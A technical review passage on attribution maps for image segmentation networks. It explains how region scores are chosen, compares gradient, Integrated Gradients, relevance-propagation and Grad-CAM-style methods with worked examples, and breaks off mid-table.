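# Attribution Maps for Image Segmentation and Their Relevance to the Task

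## What does it mean to explain a segmentation decision?

Semantic image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as road, sidewalk or car in a street scene, or polyp or healthy colon in a colonoscopy frame. Neural networks do this in medical imaging, autonomous driving, satellite mapping and industrial inspection. An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is a tool for finding out what such a network based its output on. It is a grid of numbers the size of the image, each measuring how much that location contributed to a chosen part of the output. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the image.

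People want attribution maps because a network can be right for reasons that don't hold on other images. The standard example comes from image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues recount in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025) that a classifier learned to detect huskies by the snow around them. Similarly, a segmentation network could learn to find sidewalks by the cars parked along them, and it would then do well in a city full of parked cars but badly on an empty street.

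### From scores to a mask

A colour image enters the network as three numbers per pixel. What comes out is a stack of grids, one per class, usually with the same height and width as the image. At every pixel the network has therefore produced a list of raw scores, or logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns that list into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

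Here z_c is the score for class c at that pixel, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a pixel scores 3 for sidewalk, 2 for road and 0 for car. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities come to about 0.71 for sidewalk, 0.26 for road and under 0.04 for car.

A decision rule then assigns each pixel a class. Many systems choose the most probable class, while *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) uses a threshold on the class scores. The pixels labeled sidewalk form the predicted sidewalk mask. The mask doesn't record the probabilities, so a pixel labeled sidewalk with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99. Explanation methods therefore usually work from the scores or the probabilities.

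To grade a mask, researchers compare it with one that a human annotator drew. Call the predicted mask A and the annotator's mask B. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one of them, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The Dice coefficient is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), and according to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) it is by far the most widely used measure in medical image analysis. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the annotator marked 100 pixels as sidewalk, the model marked 120, and 80 pixels are in both masks, the union has 140 pixels. The IoU is 80/140, or about 0.57, and Dice is 160/220, or about 0.73. Dice is always higher than IoU unless both are 0 or both are 1, because IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). With several classes, researchers usually report the mean IoU across classes, as in *SAM2 for Image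 and Video Segmentation* (2025).

These scores are sensitive to small errors when the object is small. Missing one pixel of a four-pixel object lowers the IoU to 0.75, while missing one pixel of a 400-pixel object lowers it only to 0.9975. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, lists this sensitivity among the limits of IoU, along with its disregard for shapes and boundaries. Pixel accuracy has a worse problem, because it can be high even when the object is segmented poorly. In *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2018) trained a network that labelled 94.9% of pixels correctly in colonoscopy images, but its IoU for polyps was only 0.587. The accuracy was high because most of the pixels in such images are background, where the network's IoU was 0.946.

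All of these numbers compare one mask with another, so two networks could get the same IoU on the same test images even if one traces sidewalks by their paving and the other by the parked cars.

### Why distant pixels can matter

A grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or an overcast sky, so a network has to use the surrounding pixels to label it. The network's architecture determines how far away those pixels can be.

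A convolutional network passes small filters, often three pixels wide, over the image in layer after layer. The receptive field of an output pixel is the set of all input pixels that can contribute to it. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of networks for medical image reconstruction, includes the formula for tracing the width of this field backwards from the output:

r_(l−1) = s_l · r_l + (k_l − s_l)

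In this formula, r_l is the width of the field measured at layer l, k_l is the width of the filter, and s_l is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. For a single output pixel, r = 1. A three-pixel filter with stride 1 widens the field to 3, and a second one below it widens it to 5. A third, with stride 2, widens it to 2 · 5 + 1 = 11. Each stride multiplies the width accumulated so far, so the field grows quickly with depth. In the study's networks it was 49 pixels wide at depth one, 143 at depth two, 331 at depth three and more than 640 at depth four. Every pixel of the image could influence every other only in the deepest networks.

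That width is an upper limit. The area that contributes meaningfully, called the effective receptive field, is usually much smaller. *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models* (2024) also distinguishes between theoretical and effective fields. U-Net is a popular network for medical segmentation, with an encoder that reduces the image to coarse features and a decoder that expands them back to full resolution.

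Transformers, the other main family of networks, have a more direct route to distant pixels. In its basic form, an attention layer computes, for each patch of the image, a weighted mix of features from all the patches, so even the first layer can draw on the whole image. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve medical segmentation models by replacing small patches around a chosen region with patches from other images and recording how the segmentation of the region changed. The models differed considerably in which surroundings mattered, and the same model could differ from one image to the next. This does not fully match the usual view, which the paper summarises, that convolutional networks exploit local patterns and transformers capture global dependencies. Because the architecture only limits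 which parts of an image could have influenced a label, attribution maps are used to try to identify the parts that did.

### The mask and the map

A segmentation mask marks where the sidewalk is, while an attribution map marks what in the image made the model call it sidewalk. These can be different places. The highest attribution values may lie on the paving inside the mask, along the kerb at its edge, or on a parked car in the context, which is everything outside the object. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond* (Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova, 2024) cites a U-Net that detected the sky mainly because of the trees next to it. Even a flawless sky mask would not have shown that the model relied on the trees.

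A map also needs a defined output to explain. Segmenting an image of 256 by 256 pixels involves 65,536 labelling decisions, and a separate map for each would be too many to read. Jiang and colleagues point out that the decisions are also not independent, because one input pixel can affect many outputs and one output can depend on the values of others. Practitioners therefore pick a group of output pixels, called the target region, and explain a single number computed from it.

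A good attribution map is harder to define for segmentation than for classification. Someone checking a dog classifier can at least expect the map to highlight the dog. For segmentation, Gipiškis and colleagues ask whether the map should fill the whole object or only follow its boundary, and whether the strongest evidence may lie outside the object altogether. Annotators can draw the correct mask, but they can't mark what led a particular network to produce its own, so there is no reference map to compare against.

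Rizzo and colleagues distinguish the evidence in an explanation, which is any information that comes from the model, from the interpretation people give it. For example, high values on a bicycle in an attribution map are evidence. The claim that the network recognises riders by their bicycles is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even if every value in the map was calculated correctly.

### Convincing, true to the model, proper to the task

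Plausibility is how convincing a map looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. Rizzo and colleagues take both terms from Jacovi and Goldberg and treat them as independent, so a map can have either without the other. Task relevance is a separate question about the evidence itself. Even if a map shows exactly what the model used, someone still has to decide whether the model should have used it.

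Most work on segmentation has tested only plausibility, often by printing a few heatmaps side by side. Of the 33 medical studies that Gipiškis and colleagues tabulate, seven evaluated their explanations quantitatively. Two years later, in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) still found that researchers almost always judged segmentation maps by eye. They object that a map computed from gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in a value) can highlight features that merely occur together with the ones that matter.

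Wickstrøm and colleagues' polyp study shows how easily this misleads. To see which pixels mattered, they used Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. The maps highlighted the edges of the polyps, and the researchers concluded that their networks were using edge information. A few months later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried the method on image classifiers whose learned weights they had replaced with random values. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, although plain gradient maps did. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training and no model.

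The bright outlines around the polyps are therefore weak evidence that the networks relied on outlines, because we would expect to see highlighted edges whether or not the networks needed them. Examining the maps more closely cannot settle which is the case. The maps still have some value, since Wickstrøm and colleagues' two networks produced different maps for the same image, which a pure edge detector could not do. How the method is judged also depends somewhat on the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed a later version that used images combining several objects or parts of objects.

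Judging task relevance requires knowledge that no attribution map contains. Task-relevant evidence is image content that the task definition allows as a reason for the label and that stays informative when incidental conditions change. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray, which may predict the patient's age but has no clinical bearing on it. They add that deciding that a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. The location of evidence in the image cannot replace this knowledge, because relevant evidence can lie outside the object's mask. For example, a bicycle is outside its rider's mask, but riding something is what distinguishes a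 rider from a pedestrian, so a model that uses the bicycle to label the rider is using a proper reason.

A faithful attribution map can show that a network made a decision for a bad reason. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) examined a photograph in which a network had labelled a cow as a horse. They searched for the smallest part of the context that preserves the prediction, and the resulting map highlighted the road. When they removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly, which supports the map by showing that the surroundings caused the mistake. Hoyer and colleagues say the network had learned to associate roads with horses more than with cows, which is a reasonable interpretation but cannot be established from one photograph.

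An unfaithful map can hide a bad reason for a decision, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found with image classifiers. They blurred the background in training images of one class, so that blur alone predicted the label. To confirm that the classifiers depended on the blur, they required that adding it to images a classifier had put in other classes move more than 85% of them into the blurred class. None of the four attribution methods they tried could reliably reveal this dependence, so anyone who approved the classifiers because of those maps would have approved a defect. The maps may still contain some information about the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a measure from information theory and found that such explanations carry a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on a spurious signal. Automated checks might be able to use that information,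 but a person looking at a heatmap is less likely to.

### A short history

Attribution maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they analyse a trained model without altering it (Wan, Gao and colleagues, *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, 2025). The main techniques come from work on image classification between 2013 and 2017: gradient maps, occlusion (covering part of the image and measuring the effect) and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the network's internal features. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to segmentation in July 2018. Hoyer and colleagues presented their 2019 method as the first extension to dense prediction (tasks with an output at every pixel), and the May 2024 survey by Gipiškis and colleagues repeats the credit, although its own table includes the 2018 paper. The 2019 work added a general way of tying a map to a chosen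 region of the output. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) included a table of explanation methods for segmentation and remarked that there were comparatively few. The survey by Gipiškis and colleagues was the first comprehensive one for segmentation and reported that no paper had yet been devoted to evaluating the explanations. Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark for that purpose in March 2026. By September 2026, *PiPS* (2026), a paper on explaining segmentations through typical parts of objects, described post-hoc explanation of segmentation as extensively explored, but attribution maps were still being criticised as unstable.

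## Which part of the predicted mask is being explained?

A classifier outputs one score per class, but a segmentation model outputs one for every class at every pixel. The user therefore reduces the scores in the target region to a single number, the region score, and the map's meaning depends on how they do this.

Most region scores are weighted sums:

S = Σ_j Σ_c w_(j,c) · z_(j,c)

Here z_(j,c) is the score for class c at output pixel j, and w_(j,c) is the weight the user gives it. A weight of zero leaves a score out. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, describe this as explaining every output pixel separately and then adding the maps together with the same weights. In their example, one map explains a whole segmented bus and another explains only the pixels of its wheels.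 Other weights correspond to other questions:

| Target | Scores with non-zero weight | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | "Sidewalk" at a single pixel | Why is this point sidewalk? |
| A part | "Bus" at the pixels of the wheels | Why do the wheels count as bus? |
| One object | "Bus" at the pixels of one bus | Why is this a bus? |
| A whole class | "Bus" at every pixel labelled bus | What do all the bus labels in this image depend on? |
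| An error | "Person" at the pixels of a pole labelled person | Why did the model mistake the pole for a person? |
| A contrast | "Sidewalk" (+1) and "road" (−1) at the same pixels | Why sidewalk and not road? |

### Choosing the pixels

*Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) adapts Grad-CAM to segmentation by summing the logits over a chosen set of pixels, which can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. Its map for the class "sky", probably the one that Gipiškis and colleagues cite, highlights a tree most strongly. The score for this map summed the sky logits of every pixel in the image, including those of the road, the buildings and the tree itself, so the tree may stand out partly because it affects the logits of pixels that the model did not label as sky. Vinogradova and colleagues say only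 that the tree may be informative for predicting sky. Summing over just the pixels labelled sky would have tested that more directly.

When the object is small, a target score computed over the whole image covers mostly pixels outside the object. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained a U-Net to find the tip of a fatigue crack from measurements of how a metal surface deforms. Their training masks mark the tip as 5 by 5 pixels on a 256 by 256 grid, or 0.04% of the area. They explained the mean logit over the whole output because this retains the most information. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, object that such an aggregate mixes the evidence for all output pixels, including those outside the class, and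 produces confusing maps. Several gradient-based methods did well in Talies and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests, so the mean logit was usable. But the tests compared attribution methods rather than scores, and Talies and colleagues also noticed that changing the score changed the heatmap.

A common alternative is to sum the logits only inside the predicted mask, as in *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025). Sakib and colleagues use the annotated mask instead, partly because it is never empty, but this changes what is being explained. If a model finds 60 of a polyp's 100 pixels, the predicted mask contains only pixels the model labeled as polyp, while 40% of the annotated mask is pixels it labeled as something else. The annotated mask is useful for asking what supports the class where the object really is, but new images don't have one.

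Users can also compare the two masks to find errors to explain. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) gives two examples: a traffic pole labelled as a person (a false positive for "person") and a person labelled as a fire hydrant (a false negative). For the first, the user would explain the person score at only the pole's pixels, because any real people in the picture would otherwise dominate the map. For the second, the user could explain either of two scores at the missed person's pixels. The hydrant score shows what led the model to the wrong label, and the person score shows what evidence it had for a person.

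### When output pixels cancel out

Suppose the target region has two output pixels, and the image has two inputs, a and b. The gradient of the first pixel's score is (3, −2), so a small increase in a raises the score by about three times that amount, and a small increase in b lowers it by about twice that amount. The gradient of the second pixel's score is (1, 2). The mean of the two gradients is (2, 0), so the map shows zero attribution for b even though both pixels' scores depend on it.

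The zero is correct for the mean score, because a small change in b does not change the mean. It misleads only if the reader concludes that the model ignored b. A kerb, for example, could get a zero if it raises the sidewalk score on one side and lowers it on the other, and the target region covers both sides.

Averaging the absolute values would give (2, 2), which shows both dependencies but not their direction. Keeping the value with the largest magnitude, including its sign, would give 3 for a, but b would be a tie between −2 and 2. Both options need a separate gradient for every output pixel, whereas the gradient of a mean takes only one pass through the network. A smaller target region can also help, because it contains fewer pixels whose gradients could conflict.

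*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) notes that positive and negative logits can also cancel when summed over a whole image, leaving a low total for a class. Summing only over the pixels predicted as that class avoids this, but the total can then become very large. The paper therefore also divides the total by an approximate pixel count, computed by adding up probabilities because an ordinary count has no gradient. One can also explain the count alone, which shows what made the predicted region as large as it is.

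If the region is fixed, dividing the sum by the number of pixels in the region rescales the gradient map without changing its pattern. The choice between sum and mean therefore matters mainly when comparing values across objects of different sizes.

### Logits or probabilities

Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A map of the sidewalk logit can therefore highlight something that supports road and car just as much. A map of the sidewalk probability excludes such shared evidence, as the gradient of the softmax shows:

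∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) · (∇z_c − Σ_(k≠c) α_k ∇z_k), with α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

The second bracket contains the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients, with more weight on more probable classes. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) showed that this equivalence holds for a range of gradient-based methods. For the pixel in the previous section with logits of 3 for sidewalk, 2 for road and 0 for car, the weights are 0.88 for road and 0.12 for car, so a map of its sidewalk probability mostly shows why the model scored sidewalk higher than road.

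The factor p_c (1 − p_c) matters little when explaining a single output, but in a region it changes how much each pixel counts. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Sakib and colleagues use the mean probability as the region score, so a pixel at 0.5 has about 25 times as much influence on the gradient as a pixel at 0.99. The map therefore gives more weight to places where the model's predictions were uncertain, often the edges of objects. The gradient of a mean logit does not include this factor.

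*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the difference between explaining logits and probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. Many segmentation models have only a few classes, so the choice probably matters more for them. A model with a single output for "polyp or not" is a special case because its logit already contrasts the two classes.

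### Why sidewalk and not road?

A user can also choose the competing class directly, by explaining the sidewalk logit minus the road logit. Suppose a flat grey surface raises both logits by 2, while a kerb raises sidewalk by 1 and lowers road by 1. A map of the sidewalk logit gives the surface 2 and the kerb 1, while a map of the difference gives the surface 0 and the kerb 2. The surface may still distinguish sidewalk from car, so the difference map is valid only for the two classes it compares.

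*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that people misread maps when they don't know which question a map was made to answer. Besides contrastive questions, it distinguishes questions about a class ("why husky?") from questions about a group ("why dog?"). In a street scene, a group question might be why the model labels a region as some kind of vehicle, whether car, truck or bus.

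Wang and Wang use a photograph of a black-footed albatross to show what a contrast can add. A classifier gave albatross a probability of 0.22 and northern fulmar 0.73. They blurred the pixels that a map marked as evidence against albatross, which should have raised the probability of albatross. With ordinary Grad-CAM, that probability fell to 0.01 because the two classes depended on much the same parts of the bird. With the contrastive version, it rose to 0.84.

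Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and also found an advantage for the contrastive version. They used bird photographs with a strong second candidate class and blurred every pixel except those that a map marked as supporting that class. The second class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the contrastive version. However, they could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, which had much smaller negative areas than theirs.

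When there are many rival classes, *DiffGradCAM* (2025) can subtract their mean logit, their highest logit, or a smooth combination that favours the high ones. The mean can be a poor choice, since Eriksson and colleagues found that it gave almost the same maps as no contrast. Recent work also applies contrasts to concepts, the recognisable patterns that a network encodes. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) separates concepts that two classes share from those that favour one of them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, although Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, also tested their method on a model that segments tumours in stained tissue.

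### One lesion among many

Patients with multiple sclerosis often have dozens of lesions in the brain, and a doctor may want to know why a model marked a particular one. Spagnolo and colleagues made attribution maps for single lesions. Their 4,023 scans of 687 patients were either FLAIR, in which lesions look bright, or MPRAGE, in which they look dark. Their three-dimensional U-Net reached a Dice score of 0.60.

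To isolate lesions, they kept the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) with a probability above 0.3, grouped those that touched, and used each group of at least 5 mm³ as a target region. They computed the gradient of the logit at every voxel in the region, repeated this for 50 copies of the scan with added noise, and combined the results. Averaging over the lesion gave larger lesions systematically lower values, because voxels far apart hardly affect each other. To compare lesions of different sizes, they instead kept the value with the largest magnitude, including its sign.

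The FLAIR maps were positive inside the lesion and negative around it, so a brighter lesion in darker surroundings would have had a higher score. The MPRAGE maps showed the reverse, as expected. FLAIR had more influence, with a median of 0.50 for its positive values compared with −0.20 for the negative values of MPRAGE. Other lesions nearby had values close to zero, which suggests that the maps were specific to the chosen lesion.

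The highest value in each FLAIR map also varied with whether the model was right. Its median was 2.00 for correctly detected lesions, 1.63 for false alarms, 1.20 for missed lesions and 0.47 for healthy tissue. Spagnolo and colleagues suggest using this peak value to flag errors. The differences are statistically clear, but with more than 6,000 regions they would be even if the groups overlapped heavily, so the peak may not identify an individual false alarm. Lesion size might also explain part of the pattern, because a maximum over more voxels tends to be higher. Using the peak to flag a missed lesion would require someone to point out where to look first.

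To measure how much context the model needed, Spagnolo and colleagues also took 178 lesions of similar size, blacked out everything else and restored the surrounding tissue layer by layer. The model did not detect lesions on a black background, but it detected all 178 with 7 mm of tissue around them. The scores kept rising until the margin reached 12 to 15 mm. The model evidently uses the surroundings, although the exact distances may partly reflect its reaction to an unnatural black border.

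### From voxels to organs

A CT scan of 512 by 512 by 512 voxels with 17 classes produces more than two billion attribution values, far too many to inspect. Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, add them up by organ. For each class, they first sum the logits over the voxels that the model assigned to it and compute a map for that score. They then calculate how much of the map for organ a lies in organ b:

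e_(b→a) = Σ_(i in b) |A_a(i)| / Σ_i |A_a(i)|

Here A_a(i) is the attribution of voxel i in the map for organ a. If the absolute values for the pulmonary vein add up to 500 and 200 of that lies in the heart, the heart's share is 0.4. Averaging the shares over patients gives a 17 by 17 table instead of billions of numbers.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues applied this to a transformer-based chest segmentation model, using 32 public and 127 private scans. The model relied mostly on the ribs themselves to segment the ribs, but relied heavily on the heart and lungs to segment the pulmonary vein. It used the least context for the trachea and thyroid gland, while nearly all of the attribution for the lungs lay outside them.

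These shares are a rough guide. A large organ can collect a large share from many weak values. Taking absolute values combines evidence for and against a label, and it can't restore anything that cancelled out when the logits were summed. The underlying voxel maps were also only moderately faithful. On the public scans, the correlation between attribution and the effect of removing voxels was 0.33, compared with 0.16 or less for the perturbation-based methods.

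The shares can still help find unusual patients. For the lower lobe of the right lung, the scans that stood out most came from patients with profound changes in or near that lung. How unusual a scan looked was significantly correlated with the Dice score for 8 of the 17 classes. The correlation was strongest for the right lower lobe, at 0.61, but for the left lower lobe it was 0.19 and not significant. Because the check needs no annotated mask, it could help hospitals find scans that a model may have segmented badly, at least for some organs.

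## How do gradients and activations produce an attribution map?

After the user chooses a region score S, the attribution method traces it back to locations in the image. Gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation trace it to the pixels. Grad-CAM and related methods stop at a layer inside the network and enlarge the result to the size of the image. All of these methods need access to the network's internals, and the simplest need only one forward and one backward pass.

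### The plain gradient

The simplest map is the gradient of the region score:

M_i = ∂S / ∂x_i

Here x_i is one input value, such as the red value of a pixel, and M_i is the rate at which S changes with x_i. Hoyer and colleagues add up the absolute values of M_i for a pixel's three colours to get one number per pixel.

A negative gradient means that brightening the voxel would lower the class score, so a structure that looks dark can have negative gradients inside it, as the lesions in the MPRAGE scans did. This makes the sign easy to misread. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) applies plain gradients to a model that finds blood vessels in 3D scans, and interprets positive values as influence towards "vessel" and negative values as influence towards "background", which is not strictly what the sign means. In photographs, the sign also varies with the scene. Smilkov,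 Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a bright one would have gradients of opposite sign. They got clearer pictures by using absolute values.

A gradient also describes only very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce f to 0. Similarly, paving that makes a model certain of "sidewalk" can get a low gradient, because slightly more of it would make little difference to the model's output.

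### Why raw gradient maps are noisy

A plain gradient map usually looks like a scatter of bright dots. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small to be meaningful, though they allowed that the isolated pixels might really matter to the network. To illustrate the fluctuation, they gradually added noise to an image, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The classifier labelled every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

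Some of the noise comes from the way networks shrink images. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) demonstrates this with an image made entirely of ones and a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every two-by-two block and 1 at the other three, even though all the pixels are identical.

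Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found a similar checkerboard after max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so passes the whole gradient to one position. An untrained network showed a similar increase in fine-grained noise, so training was not the cause. When they filtered the fine detail out of the gradient, it still predicted the model's response to small changes about as well as before, which suggests that much of the detail is an artefact. They studied image classifiers, but many segmentation networks shrink images with the same operations and should have the same problem.

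### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

M_smooth(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. For segmentation, the target region stays the same for every noisy copy. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the image's value range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The result measures the average sensitivity of the score over images near the original.

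The *SmoothGrad* paper validated its method by inspecting maps for 200 images, and judged them more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. One criterion was that the highlights should lie on the object and not on the background, which would penalise a correct map of a model that relies on context. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies contain values outside the valid range, such as pixels darker than black, and that these add further noise to the map.

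### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat regions by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, usually black, which stands for the absence of information, and fades in the real image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In a one-variable example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in f. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

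The baseline therefore determines what the map explains. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score close to zero, which a black image usually has for an object classifier. Such a baseline is harder to find for segmentation, because the class probabilities at each pixel add up to one even when the image is black. If a model gives "road" a mean probability of 0.6 in the target region of a black image and 0.9 in the real one, the map accounts only for the difference of 0.3. Computing the baseline's score for the region first would reveal this.

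A black baseline also gives black pixels no attribution, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for them. A black tyre would get no attribution even if the model used the tyres to find the car. A grey baseline would have the same effect on grey pixels instead. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that no single baseline suits every input. Hoyer and colleagues' version for segmentation leaves the factor out and averages the gradients along the path from black. Dark pixels can then appear on the map, but the values no longer add up to the change in the score.

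Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method mainly by proving that it has desirable properties. They argued that the experimental tests they could think of did not show whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model, or unnatural test images. Other paths from the baseline to the image also satisfy completeness, so two different maps can both add up correctly. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explores one alternative to the straight line.

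### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distribute the score itself. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron k then divides its relevance R_k among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

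Here a_i is the activation (output value) of input neuron i, and w_ik is the weight of its connection to k. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Repeating this calculation backward through the layers gives each pixel a relevance.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. The inputs receive relevance in proportion to their contributions, so they get 6 and 2. If they had contributed 3 and −1, they would get 12 and −4, which still total 8. The negative share marks an input that worked against the neuron's output. When contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their small sum produces very large shares, which can make the map noisy. When the sum is exactly zero, the formula needs an adjustment to avoid dividing by zero.

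The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but Bach and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make a map meaningful. They construct a rule that preserves the total but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction, which is often unrealistic. Sundararajan and colleagues add that two networks that compute the same function can get different relevance maps if they are built differently.

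In *Relevance analysis of MRI sequences for automatic liver tumor segmentation*, Chlebus, Abolmaali and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 3D U-Net. They computed a relevance map for each output voxel in a region, divided each map by its sum so that every voxel counted equally, and added the maps. Each map's sum equals the voxel's output, so dividing by outputs near zero could produce extreme values. The network received six types of MRI image per patient. In 20 test patients, the image taken 120 seconds after the injection of a contrast agent had the highest average relevance, and the one taken at 20 seconds had the lowest. Chlebus and colleagues proposed using such results to train models on only the most relevant types of image. Hospitals follow different scanning protocols, so more of them could use a model that needs fewer types. The researchers did not check the ranking by leaving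 images out.

### Grad-CAM and Seg-Grad-CAM

The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of grids called channels. High activations in a channel show where the pattern it responds to appears. Grad-CAM uses gradients to decide how much each channel matters and then adds the channels together. Vinogradova and colleagues' Seg-Grad-CAM does the same for a region score:

α_k = (1/N) Σ_(u,v) ∂S/∂A^k_(u,v)

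L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

A^k is the grid of activations in channel k, and N is the number of positions in it. The first formula averages the gradient over all positions to give the channel a single weight. The second adds up the weighted channels and removes negative values, so the map shows only support for the class. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

These maps are smoother than pixel gradients because the gradient passes through fewer layers and averaging evens out its fluctuations. Vinogradova and colleagues supported the method with two example images. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) still uses the method's formulas to explain brain tumour segmentation.

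### What averaging does to a region

Suppose a layer has one channel with two positions. The activations are (2, 2), and the gradient of the requested region's score is (1, 0), so only the first position affects that score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by it, which gives (1, 1) and highlights both positions. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives (2, 0), which highlights only the first.

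If the channel responds to wheels and the region is the car on the left of a street scene, Seg-Grad-CAM would also highlight the wheels of a car on the right, even if they had no effect on the left car's score. Vinogradova and colleagues note that their map can extend beyond the receptive field of the chosen pixel, so it can highlight places that could not have influenced the prediction.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, removed the averaging for classifiers. Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, brought the change to segmentation as Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM:

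L = ReLU(Σ_k ∂S/∂A^k ⊙ A^k)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. At about the same time, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, proposed a method that lies between the two extremes:

L = ReLU(Σ_k Up(Pool(∂S/∂A^k)) ⊙ A^k)

"Pool" replaces the gradients in each small window with their mean or maximum, and "Up" restores the grid to its original size. A window of one position gives the elementwise formula, and a window covering the whole grid, with the mean, gives Grad-CAM. The difference is easier to see with four positions in a row, all with an activation of 2, and a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0):

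| Method | Weights | Map |
|---|---|---|
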